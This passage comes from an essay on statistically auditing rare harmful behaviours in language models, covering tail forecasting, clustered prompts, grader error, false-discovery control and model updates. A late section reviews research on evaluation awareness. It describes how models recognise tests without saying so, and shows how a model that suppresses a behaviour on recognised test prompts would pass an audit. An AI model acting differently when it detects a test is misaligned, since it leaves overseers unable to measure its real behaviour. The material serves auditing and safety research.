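Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. One is noise from fitting a line to a few top scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. Another is curvature, since a real tail may bend away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully does not help. A kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 1,000 of deployment traffic is missing from a set of 44 prompts about 96% of the time.

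This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates. A language model wrote all their queries for a given substance from one instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than real traffic. They also used more queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures become predictable. In a test where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts made the models reply mostly in asterisks, and they do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left the replies normal. This is more a training method than an auditing method, because an auditor would have to test the altered model from scratch.

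Angell and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities themselves with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They use importance sampling: they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a "steering" vector to its internal activations, then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Their method uses a judge's verdict on whole responses instead of the fixed sentence, but it requires access to the model's weights.

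The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one harmful query, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewrites it was 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of their 7,725 rewritten queries to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so most queries in the 70% had close paraphrases in the 30%, and predicting the risk for new topics would be a harder test.

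*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise estimates individual rare events and suggests feeding the results into Jones and colleagues' forecast. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk that favours unusual outputs, so they can study those outputs as well as estimate their probability. Their experiments concern the readability of text from a small story-writing model. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead estimates a lower bound on how many responses a given prompt can produce before the first unsafe one. It is meant for prompts whose unsafe responses are too rare to appear within the sampling budget.

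In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Their method works on models that an auditor can only query from outside. If the behaviour is an extremely long response, the method finds the response length that a fixed share of prompts, say a tenth, exceeds. It then generates new prompts similar to the ones that exceeded that length, and repeats the process at greater lengths. Four steps of one tenth each reach a probability of 1 in 10,000. In some cases, including tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as few as 200 evaluations were enough. The method only works for behaviours that vary by degree, because a yes-or-no verdict has no intermediate steps. The prompts are strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities do not estimate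 how common a behaviour is in deployment.

Elicitation probabilities could also go into a test with controlled error. The hit rate in the auditor's null hypothesis is the average elicitation probability over the prompt distribution. For each prompt, let p̂ be an unbiased, non-negative estimate of its elicitation probability, such as the share of hits among 100 responses. The product over all prompts of

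1 + 9 × (p̂ − 0.0001)

is then a valid e-value for the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, because each factor has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis and the prompts are independent. With one response per prompt, p̂ is 0 or 1 and the product is almost exactly the earlier likelihood ratio. Importance-sampling estimates qualify too, if the auditor chooses the unsafe model without looking at the prompts in the test.

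The gain from this depends on how the risk is spread over prompts. If every prompt for a bad behaviour has an elicitation probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, and the auditor could measure it precisely, 4,000 prompts would give an e-value of about 10¹⁴. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces a hit and the others never do, the e-value is the same as with a single response per prompt. Jones and colleagues found that a few queries often account for much of the risk, so a real audit would probably fall between these extremes. At 100 responses per prompt, the audit would need 80 million responses for the whole list.

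## What happens when probes share prompts, templates or a grader?

So far, every response in the running example has had its own prompt, drawn independently of the others. In many evaluations, an auditor may instead sample each prompt several times, write dozens of prompts from one template, and give every response to the same grader. These practices create dependence in two places, with very different consequences.

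When responses to probes for the same behaviour are correlated, the p-value or e-value is wrong, because the binomial formula assumes independence. No later step can correct this, since BH, e-BH and the rules for combining runs all need valid inputs. When p-values are correlated across behaviours, each one can still be valid, and the correlation affects only the choice of multiple-testing rule.

### What repeated prompts cost

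If an auditor samples each of 200 prompts 20 times, the pool for a behaviour still has 4,000 responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this agreement as the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is zero if every prompt has the same hit rate, and one if every response to a given prompt has the same result.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the estimated hit rate. With b responses per prompt, it is

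1 + (b − 1)ρ,

a formula that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. At ρ = 0.3, 20 responses per prompt give a design effect of 6.7, so the 4,000 responses are worth about 600 independent ones. Sampling the same prompts more often barely helps, because 200 prompts can never be worth more than 200/0.3, or 667, independent responses.

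Clustering makes the error bars too narrow but leaves the estimated rate unchanged on average, so it is easy to overlook. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as one unit.

### One trigger prompt in a thousand

For rare behaviours, the design effect understates the problem caused by shared prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 triggers an acceptable behaviour 10% of the time and no other prompt triggers it. The average rate is then 1 in 10,000, exactly at tolerance, and ρ is about 0.1. A set of 200 prompts has about an 18% chance of containing at least one trigger prompt, and running a trigger prompt 20 times produces the behaviour twice on average. Suppose also that bad behaviours work the same way, but with one trigger prompt in 100.

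| Result in 4,000 responses | One response to each of 4,000 prompts | 20 responses to each of 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No hits, behaviour at tolerance | 67% | 84% |
| Four or more hits, behaviour at tolerance | 0.08% | 3.2% |
| No hits, bad behaviour | 1.8% | 17% |
| Four or more hits, bad behaviour | 57% | 49% |

With the pooled four-hit cutoff, 190 such acceptable behaviours produce 6.1 false flags per audit instead of 0.15. BH does even worse because it flags behaviours with three hits once 16 behaviours have at least three. Here about 19 do on average, so roughly two thirds of its flags are false, against a target of 10%. A clean pool is also weaker evidence that a behaviour is acceptable, since it is only 4.9 times as likely at tolerance as at the bad rate, compared with 37 times when every response has its own prompt.

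Whether those extra flags are false depends on whether the auditor is making a claim about the 200 prompts or about the distribution they came from. If the set includes one trigger prompt, the set's average rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the tolerance. A flag is then correct for the set, though still false for the distribution. The binomial test remains valid for claims about the set alone, because unequal hit rates with the same average don't make a high count more likely.

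Dividing the sample size by the design effect is an awkward correction here, because it would turn four hits in 4,000 responses into 1.4 hits in 1,380, and the binomial formula needs a whole number of hits. Kaur calls this correction a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt's hit rate is drawn from a beta distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the formulas for setting its mean and correlation. With the mean and ρ of the trigger-prompt example, the model gives a 2.7% chance of four or more hits, reasonably close to the true 3.2%. But the auditor has to know ρ, which is hard to estimate from a pool with only four hits. If one prompt in 2,500 triggered the behaviour a quarter of the time, the average rate would be the same, but the chance of four or more hits would be 6%.

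Counting the prompts that produce at least one hit is safer. The chance of any hit in 20 responses is at most 20 times the prompt's hit rate, so for a behaviour at tolerance it averages at most 1 in 500 across prompts. The probability that four or more of 200 prompts produce a hit is therefore at most 0.08%, however the risk is spread across prompts. This test is valid but finds the bad behaviours in the example only about 10% of the time. The same argument works for templates if the auditor draws them at random.

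E-values also have to account for shared prompts. In the trigger-prompt example, multiplying the likelihood ratios of 20 responses to one prompt gives a quantity with an expected value of about 370, when it should be at most 1. If all four hits come from one prompt, this method still gives the usual 274 for the whole pool. Treating the prompt as the unit, by using each prompt's share of hits, gives an e-value of only 2.3.

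### Which units to subsample

Random subsamples of responses don't reveal whether hits share a prompt, because responses are drawn without regard to their prompts. With four hits in the pool, a random half contains two or more of them 69% of the time, whether the hits came from four prompts or one.

Subsampling whole prompts shows whether the hits came from one prompt or several. If all four hits came from one prompt, half of the subsamples contain all four and the other half contain none. The number of hits per subsample then has four times the variance it would have if the auditor split individual responses. If the vote drops from 69% to 50% and every subsample contains either zero or four hits, the auditor can tell that the hits came from a single prompt. If the prompts come from templates, the subsamples should keep or drop whole templates.

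Splitting by prompt also restores the independence that the complementary-halves bound requires. But the bound still depends on the probability that one half produces a flag by chance. For the trigger-prompt behaviour, 100 prompts produce two or more hits 5.9% of the time, compared with 1.75% for independent responses. Using 5.9% instead of 1.75% raises the bound for 190 behaviours and an 80% vote from 0.097 false flags to 1.1.

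### How much clustering evaluations show

The trigger-prompt example is close to what researchers have measured. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled 150 responses to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe responses 0.63% of the time. If every prompt had shared that rate, about 3,500 prompts would have failed at least once, but only 290 did. Those 290 prompts failed about 12% of the time on average, which implies a ρ of at least 0.1. Angell and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful queries. For 82% of them, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

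Broadwater and Broadwater also show that an auditor can partly predict where the hidden failures are. They took the prompts with no failures in five responses and ranked them with a model trained on the other results. For Gemma, the top tenth of the ranking contained 18.7% of the failures that appeared later. The ranking helps an auditor find examples of failure, but failures found this way can't be used directly to estimate the rate over the original distribution. They shouldn't go into the pooled test without a correction for how the auditor chose the prompts.

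The design effect varies between evaluations. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ was 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, so 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule. Correlations between questions from the same rule were 0.87 to 0.91, which gives a design effect of about 40. After correction, none of the four closest comparisons between top models was statistically significant.

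Even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88, and for one pair of models it was 31.5. Clustering can be absent, however. In Arena, where people compare models on their own prompts, users rarely repeat a prompt, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no variance inflation.

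The advice to average by question before calculating standard errors goes back at least to Miller's 2024 work on error bars for language-model evaluations, which *GYROval* (2026) quotes. *GYROval* adds that the usual cluster corrections are unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters, and an audit with 20 templates would fall well below that.

Published safety reports often leave out the information needed for any correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. Kaur also warns that in adaptive red-teaming, where a tester bases each prompt on the previous answer,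 a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial.

### A grader that repeats its mistakes

A grader can create false discoveries even if every response has its own prompt. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless responses as hits, a behaviour that never occurs gets about four hits in 4,000 responses, as many as a bad one. If all 190 acceptable behaviours never occur and the same grader scores them all, about 173 of them have two or more hits. Because so many behaviours reach two hits, BH lowers its cutoff to two and flags all 173. About 95% of the flags are then wrong about the behaviour, even though the test is valid for the rate of hits.

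Subbagging can't correct grading errors, because a wrongly graded response is still wrong in every subsample that contains it. Having the same grader rate a response again doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models on VerifyBench, a set of grading tasks. The correlation between a model's repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

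An error rate of 0.1% would be very good for a grader. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a model grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, 146 of which the humans had labelled harmful. The grader caught 70 of these and raised 233 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The researchers attributed 143 of the false alarms to particular words in the response, and 118 were in the violence category. A grader like this would produce far more false alarms for some behaviours than for others.

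An auditor needs to know the grader's error rate on ordinary responses to within a small fraction of 1%, and overall accuracy is little help in estimating it. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in conversations, a model grader agreed with a human annotator on 83% to 99% of labels, depending on the factor. But the researchers oversampled the rare positive cases for human labelling, so these figures don't estimate that rate.

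### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The standard correction starts from the relation

hit rate = f + (s − f) × true rate,

where f is the grader's false-positive rate and s is its sensitivity, the share of truly harmful responses that it catches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both error rates from responses with human labels, solve for the true rate, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. In one of their examples, where the grader is wrong 10% to 30% of the time, about 200 labelled responses give an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

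Rare behaviours need far more labels. By their variance formula, it takes about 100,000 harmless responses with human labels to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in 10,000, which is as large as the tolerance.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relation into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above tolerance, so rejecting it certifies the model as safe. The test converts the tolerance into a hit rate and adjusts the cutoff for the uncertainty in f and s. The main comparison uses 100 human labels, 10,000 grader labels and a tolerance of 25%. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make no mistakes on a hundred harmless responses 90% of the time. The estimate of f and its estimated variance would then both be zero, and the test would treat the grader as having no false positives.

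Fewer labels are enough if the auditor assumes more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes limits on the grader's error rates, which reduces the variance but adds a small bias. The improvement is largest when labels are scarce. But if the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, even a bias of 0.01 percentage points would be as large as the tolerance.

Measuring the grader's accuracy once and using the result everywhere can also mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this across models and found that it could give high confidence that one model was worse than another when it was actually better. The error grows with 1/J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Reusing a calibration across 200 different behaviours carries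 a similar risk, especially if particular words trigger the grader.

Even knowing the error rates exactly wouldn't restore the lost power. With f at 0.1% and s at 90%, a behaviour at tolerance gives an average of 4.4 hits in 4,000 responses, and a bad one gives 7.6. BH would need 13 or 14 hits to flag even one behaviour, and only a few per cent of the bad behaviours would have that many.

For rare behaviours, it is better to have people check every hit. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag roughly 800 harmless responses among the audit's 800,000, few enough for people to read. If the human labels are right, the number of confirmed hits can't exceed the number of harmful responses, so the original binomial test is valid again. The test still loses power because the grader misses some harmful responses. With the 48% sensitivity measured in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*,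 the chance that a bad behaviour has four confirmed hits falls from 57% to about 13%. At that grader's false-positive rate, people would also have to read about 38,000 false alarms.

### Valid p-values that move together

Even if the auditor has a valid p-value for each behaviour, the p-values may be related because the behaviours share prompts, responses or a baseline. BH keeps its guarantee if the p-values satisfy PRDS. A set of p-value lists is "increasing" if raising any of the p-values in a list never takes the list out of the set. PRDS holds if, for each true null hypothesis and every increasing set, the probability that the list of all the p-values is in the set never falls as that hypothesis's p-value rises.

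PRDS can hold when a single condition raises or lowers all the hit rates together, such as a sampling setting chosen at random for the whole audit, if the counts are independent once that setting is fixed. Shared prompts don't guarantee PRDS, because prompts that make a model more cautious reduce harmful answers but increase unnecessary refusals. An audit that tests for both on the same prompts can therefore have negatively related p-values. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, note that PRDS fails for negatively correlated test statistics, and for two-sided tests whenever the statistics are correlated.

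A shared baseline is a more favourable case. An auditor might compare severity scores under each of 200 system prompts with the same set of baseline scores from the default prompt. If the baseline responses happen to be unusually mild, all 200 prompts look worse. In *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control*, Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove that PRDS holds in this setting for p-values based on where a chosen quantile of each group's scores ranks among the baseline scores. The proof requires independent groups, so it doesn't cover an audit that reuses the same user prompts in every group. Their 2025 preprint also proves PRDS for one-sided comparisons of normally distributed samples.

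Their method reuses the whole baseline for every comparison, but the baseline must be large to detect rare behaviours. If a group has 4,000 responses and its four most severe responses score higher than everything in a baseline of the same size, the p-value based on the fourth-highest score is still about 6%. The baseline would need about 23,000 responses, none of them as severe, before BH at 10% could flag that group on its own. The method also tests a different null hypothesis, that the group and the baseline have the same distribution, however harmful that distribution is.

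When an auditor can't justify PRDS, e-BH and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction still control the FDR. The correction's divisor grows slowly, from 5.9 for 200 tests to 7.5 for 1,000. In the running example, the corrected procedure requires five hits to flag a behaviour, unless at least ten behaviours have four. Neither method corrects for invalid inputs. In the trigger-prompt example, even a fixed cutoff of five hits gives 2.7 false flags per audit alongside 3.8 correct ones.

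### Rare audits with many false flags

FDR control can hold even when a few audits go badly wrong. Suppose the auditor scores all the behaviours on the same 4,000 responses, and the 190 acceptable behaviours always occur together, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 responses. Each acceptable behaviour is then exactly at tolerance.

If the pool contains fewer than two such responses, BH flags none of the 190. In the 6.2% of audits with two or more, all 190 have a p-value of at most 0.062, below the BH threshold of 0.095 for rank 190, so BH flags them all. About 95% of the flags in those audits are false, but the false discovery rate, which averages over all audits, is about 6%, within the 10% target. The average number of false flags is 11.7, compared with 0.15 when the behaviours are independent. E-BH would need three such responses to flag the 190, which happens in 0.8% of audits.

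Kluger and Owen studied when BH produces such bursts. They simulated 22,283 tests with correlations based on gene data from a muscular dystrophy study, and found a long tail of runs with a high false discovery proportion even though the FDR stayed below 10%. When correlations existed only within blocks of 100 tests, the proportion usually stayed close to its average. The risk is greatest when correlations are strong across the whole list and few effects are real. A safety audit could easily meet both conditions if it uses one grader or one set of prompts for every behaviour. An auditor who sees a long list of flags should therefore check whether they all come from the same few responses.

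Some newer methods try to control the false discovery proportion in the audit at hand. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an analyst could do this under any dependence if they knew how the test statistics of the true null hypotheses were distributed in that particular dataset. The proposed method estimates this distribution by splitting the data into at least three parts and fitting a mixture model. The theory assumes no ties between the test statistics, but in the running example about two thirds of the acceptable behaviours are tied at zero hits.

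### Learning the dependence by subsampling

Subsampling can also help to set the cutoff. Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2008), in *Control of the false discovery rate under dependence*, use it to estimate how the test statistics vary together, so that they don't have to guard against every possible form of dependence. In an audit that scores the same prompts for all behaviours, the method would work roughly like this:

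1. Draw many subsamples of prompts, much smaller than the full set, and calculate the test statistics for all behaviours on each one. This preserves the relations between behaviours.
2. Use these results to find the lowest cutoff that would keep the FDR within the target if only one null hypothesis were true. Then find the next cutoff for two true null hypotheses, and so on up to the full list.
3. Compare the strongest result in the full data with the last of these cutoffs, the second strongest with the one before it, and so on. Stop at the first result that fails, and flag all the behaviours before it.

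Bootstrapping can find more real effects than BH when tests are strongly correlated. Romano and colleagues simulated 50 tests with ten real effects, 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between tests. The bootstrap version of their method found 6.0 of the ten effects, compared with 3.7 for BH, and its FDR was right at the 10% target. With independent tests, the two methods found the same number. The subsampling version did poorly at this sample size, and they called its results "not very satisfactory".

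Their proof for subsampling is a large-sample result. It requires that, as the dataset grows, the subsamples also grow but become a vanishing fraction of it, the test statistics of the true null hypotheses approach a continuous distribution, and the test finds every real effect with probability approaching one. The running example is far from meeting these conditions. The pooled test finds only 57% of the bad behaviours, and in a subsample of 200 responses, the statistic is usually zero even for a bad behaviour.

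The responses also provide very little evidence about dependence between behaviours. For any two acceptable behaviours with independent hits, there is an 89% chance that at least one has no hits in any of the 4,000 responses. In that case, no subsample can show whether their hits tend to occur together.

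## What happens when the model or the prompts change between runs?

A random subsample fairly represents the pool of responses it comes from, which may not fairly represent the model. The calculations so far assumed that all 4,000 responses for a behaviour came from one distribution, with the same model, system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), source of prompts and grader. Any of these can change during an audit that runs for weeks.

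Williams and colleagues found that the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. For the median category, however, rates varied more within one release than between one release and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a release.

Auditors also replace old prompts, often with harder ones. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave harassing responses to 21% of the prompts in the harassment set, compared with 0.063% of responses in ordinary use. If an auditor switches to prompts like these halfway through, the hit rate can rise several hundredfold with no change in the model.

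Changing the grader can have a similar effect. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested whether rewording the context of harmful requests changed how often 35 open-weight models complied. One of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect with a keyword grader, and 21 did with a language-model grader.

As with prompts that have unequal hit rates, the pooled count still gives a valid test of the average rate, but the auditor may not care about the average. If a behaviour never occurs in the first 18 batches and occurs at a rate of 5 in 10,000 in the last two, its average rate is 0.5 in 10,000. That is within tolerance, even though the current model's rate is five times the tolerance.

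### A behaviour that appears in the last two batches

Suppose a new version of the model arrives before batch 19, and a behaviour that never occurred before now occurs in 5 of every 1,000 responses. The last two batches contain 400 responses, so the auditor can expect about two hits there and none in the earlier batches.

Two hits in 400 responses from the new version have a p-value of 0.078%, the same as four hits in 4,000. Pooling them with 3,600 clean responses from the old version dilutes this evidence, because two hits in 4,000 have a p-value of 6.2%.

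An auditor who knows when the version changed can plan a separate test of the last two batches. If the auditor chooses that test only after noticing two hits close together, the p-value of 0.078% is too low, because the auditor would have tested batches 5 and 6 had the hits been there. There are 19 pairs of consecutive batches. For a behaviour that stays at tolerance throughout, the chance that at least one pair contains two or more hits is about 1.1%, 14 times that p-value. With 190 such behaviours, that makes about two false flags per audit.

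| Rule for flagging | False flag, behaviour at tolerance | Finds the late behaviour | Finds a steady behaviour at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hits in the pool | 0.078% | 14% | 57% |
| Two hits in the last two batches, planned in advance | 0.078% | 59% | 6% |
| Two hits in any two consecutive batches | 1.1% | 59% | 56% |
| Three hits in any two consecutive batches | at most 0.02% | 32% | at most 15% |

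The last rule is a fair way to search for behaviours that appear late when the auditor doesn't know when they start. It finds more than twice as many of them as the pooled test does, but it misses most of the steady behaviours. If the auditor also searches windows of every length, the correction has to account for all 210 of them.

E-values allow a gentler correction, in which the auditor splits the starting dollar into twenty equal shares, one per batch, and starts betting each share when its batch begins. The total is still a valid e-value because it is an average of valid e-values. With one hit in each of the last two batches, the total is about 21, compared with 2.7 if the whole dollar is bet from the first batch. An e-value of 21 isn't enough on its own for e-BH to flag the behaviour, but it is a good reason to run more prompts on the new version.

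Random subsampling can't reveal this kind of change. Each random half contains about half of every batch, so it mixes old and new responses in about the same proportions as the pool. With two hits in the pool, a quarter of the halves contain both, whether the hits came from the last two batches or from batches 3 and 14.

Comparing consecutive blocks does keep the order. If the rate never changed, two hits would both fall in the last 400 of 4,000 responses only about 1% of the time. The auditor has to choose the block beforehand, though, because two hits fall in the same or neighbouring batches about 14% of the time by chance. The comparison also tests a different null hypothesis, that the rate is constant, so a behaviour can fail the test while staying within tolerance throughout, or pass it despite being far above tolerance from the start.

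### Borrowing evidence from older batches

Testing only the new batches avoids dilution but throws away 90% of the data. Lee, Bashari and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic-Powered Multiple Testing with FDR Control*, propose a compromise called SynthBH. It lets an analyst use older or artificially generated data without assuming that they resemble the new data. For each hypothesis, the analyst computes two p-values:

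- p, from the trusted data alone
- p̃, from the trusted and borrowed data together, which may be invalid

The analyst also chooses a base level α and an extra allowance ε for errors that the borrowed data may cause. SynthBH then amounts to running ordinary BH at level α on the modified value

min(p, max(p̃, cp)), with c = α/(α + ε).

If the borrowed data weaken the evidence, the minimum restores p, so clean results from an old version can't hide a problem in the new one. If they strengthen it, the maximum keeps the modified value from falling below cp, which is p/2 when α and ε are equal.

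The guarantee also depends on this limit. A hypothesis can pass a BH threshold of αk/m only if cp is at most αk/m, which means that p is at most (α + ε)k/m. Every false discovery must therefore pass this more lenient BH threshold on trusted data alone. Lee and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most (α + ε) times the share of hypotheses that are null, however misleading the borrowed data are.

The proof requires a version of PRDS that covers both the pooled and the trusted p-values. For hit counts, this condition holds if the behaviours are independent of each other and the old responses are independent of the new ones, because fewer new hits for a behaviour raise both its p-values without changing those of other behaviours. Shared prompts can violate the condition, as they can for BH.

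In simulations with 200 trusted and 1,000 borrowed observations per hypothesis, good borrowed data gave SynthBH more power than BH on the trusted data, and its FDR stayed near the base level of 10%. When the borrowed data wrongly suggested an effect for every hypothesis, pooling all the data led to an extremely high FDR, while SynthBH's FDR stayed within its 20% limit. On three outlier-detection datasets, including credit-card fraud and network attacks, SynthBH also found more outliers than BH on the trusted data when the borrowed data were informative.

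The paper also applies SynthBH to cancer drugs, testing 100 links between genetic features and drug response in breast and lung cancer cells and borrowing data from other cancers. SynthBH made more discoveries than BH did on the trusted data. Nobody knows which links are real, so the researchers scored each by how often BH found it in ten random 80% subsets of the breast and lung cancer data. SynthBH's discoveries had high scores, but this subsampling vote measures whether a finding is stable rather than whether it is true.

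An auditor who wants a firm 10% limit can set α and ε to 5% each, because the limit applies to their sum. SynthBH then never flags anything that plain BH at 10% would not flag on the new, trusted batches alone. Plain BH therefore finds at least as many bad behaviours, with the same worst-case guarantee, but SynthBH raises fewer false flags when the old data are reliable.

It also can't make up for a lack of new data. In the running example, a behaviour with no hits in the last 400 responses has p = 1, and halving that to 0.5 doesn't help. In practice, the behaviour needs two new hits to be flagged. If its rate stays at 1 in 1,000, that happens only 6% of the time. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, SynthBH likewise had no power when the trusted sample was very small.

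### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that a prompt is a test, so even a consistent audit can measure the wrong rate of harmful behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and there is now plenty of evidence that models are capable of it.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Much of this difference seems to come from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Nayan and colleagues found that several open models that had seemed good at spotting evaluations did no better than chance once the researchers separated the format of a prompt from its purpose.

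It's harder to tell whether a model recognised a test while it was answering. Developers usually search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. It cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0%. Anthropic also reports that its later model Mythos 5 does not always say so when it recognises a test.

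Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on internal activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. But a classifier can do that without detecting whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning it in its reasoning. They tried three families of interpretability methods, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

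The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed:

- In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model refused 63.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned a test and 36.3% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, since a blatantly harmful request could prompt both the remark and the refusal.
- *Value Leakage* (2026) is closer to a controlled experiment. Its researchers measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly in almost all the models shown.
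- Nayan and colleagues found that average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader. But it fell to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real, so the models may have reacted to any sign that the answer mattered.
- Other experiments, which Donnelly and colleagues cite, inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models. The effects on their answers were small at most.

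I would not assume from this that models generally hide bad behaviour in tests, but they could badly damage an audit if they did. Suppose a behaviour occurs at 1 in 1,000 in use, and the model recognises 95% of the audit's prompts as tests and never shows the behaviour on those. The hit rate in the audit is then 5 in 100,000, half the tolerance. The null hypothesis is true for the audit's prompts, so a correctly working test will almost never flag the behaviour, and more batches would only strengthen the false conclusion that its rate in use is within the tolerance.

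### From the audit's prompts to real use

The binomial test checks whether a behaviour's rate is above tolerance on the audit's prompts, and FDR control covers that claim. Developers and regulators usually want to know whether the rate is above tolerance in use. If the audit consists mostly of attacks that real users rarely try, a flag that is correct for the audit's prompts can be a false discovery about use.

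If the auditor knows how the audit's prompts differ from those in use, reweighting the audit's results can give an estimated rate in use. Suppose half of the audit's 4,000 prompts for a behaviour are adversarial, but only 1% of prompts in use are. Each response to an adversarial prompt then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each response to an ordinary prompt gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Four hits on adversarial prompts give an estimated rate in use of 4 × 0.02/4,000, or 2 in 100,000. A single hit on an ordinary prompt counts as much as 99 adversarial hits and gives an estimated rate of about 5 in 10,000.

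The weighted hits no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the original p-value doesn't apply. The auditor can instead use an e-value that multiplies, over all responses,

1 + 9 × (weight × hit − 0.0001),

where "hit" is 1 or 0. This is valid for the rate in use if the prompts are independent and the auditor fixes correct weights in advance. An adversarial hit multiplies the evidence by about 1.2, and an ordinary hit by about 19.

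Reweighting cannot account for a kind of prompt that the audit doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in real use asks the model to operate a newly released tool, and half of those prompts trigger the behaviour. Those prompts alone produce a rate of 5 in 10,000, five times the tolerance. An audit that predates the tool has no hits from such prompts to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that the model responds in the same way to audit prompts and real prompts of the same kind. That assumption would fail if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

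### Simulating use before release

Williams and colleagues go further and replace the audit's prompts with real ones. Their method works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write a fixed grading instruction for every kind worth tracking.
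4. Use the share of responses with each misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

This largely removed the signs that the conversations were tests. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness.

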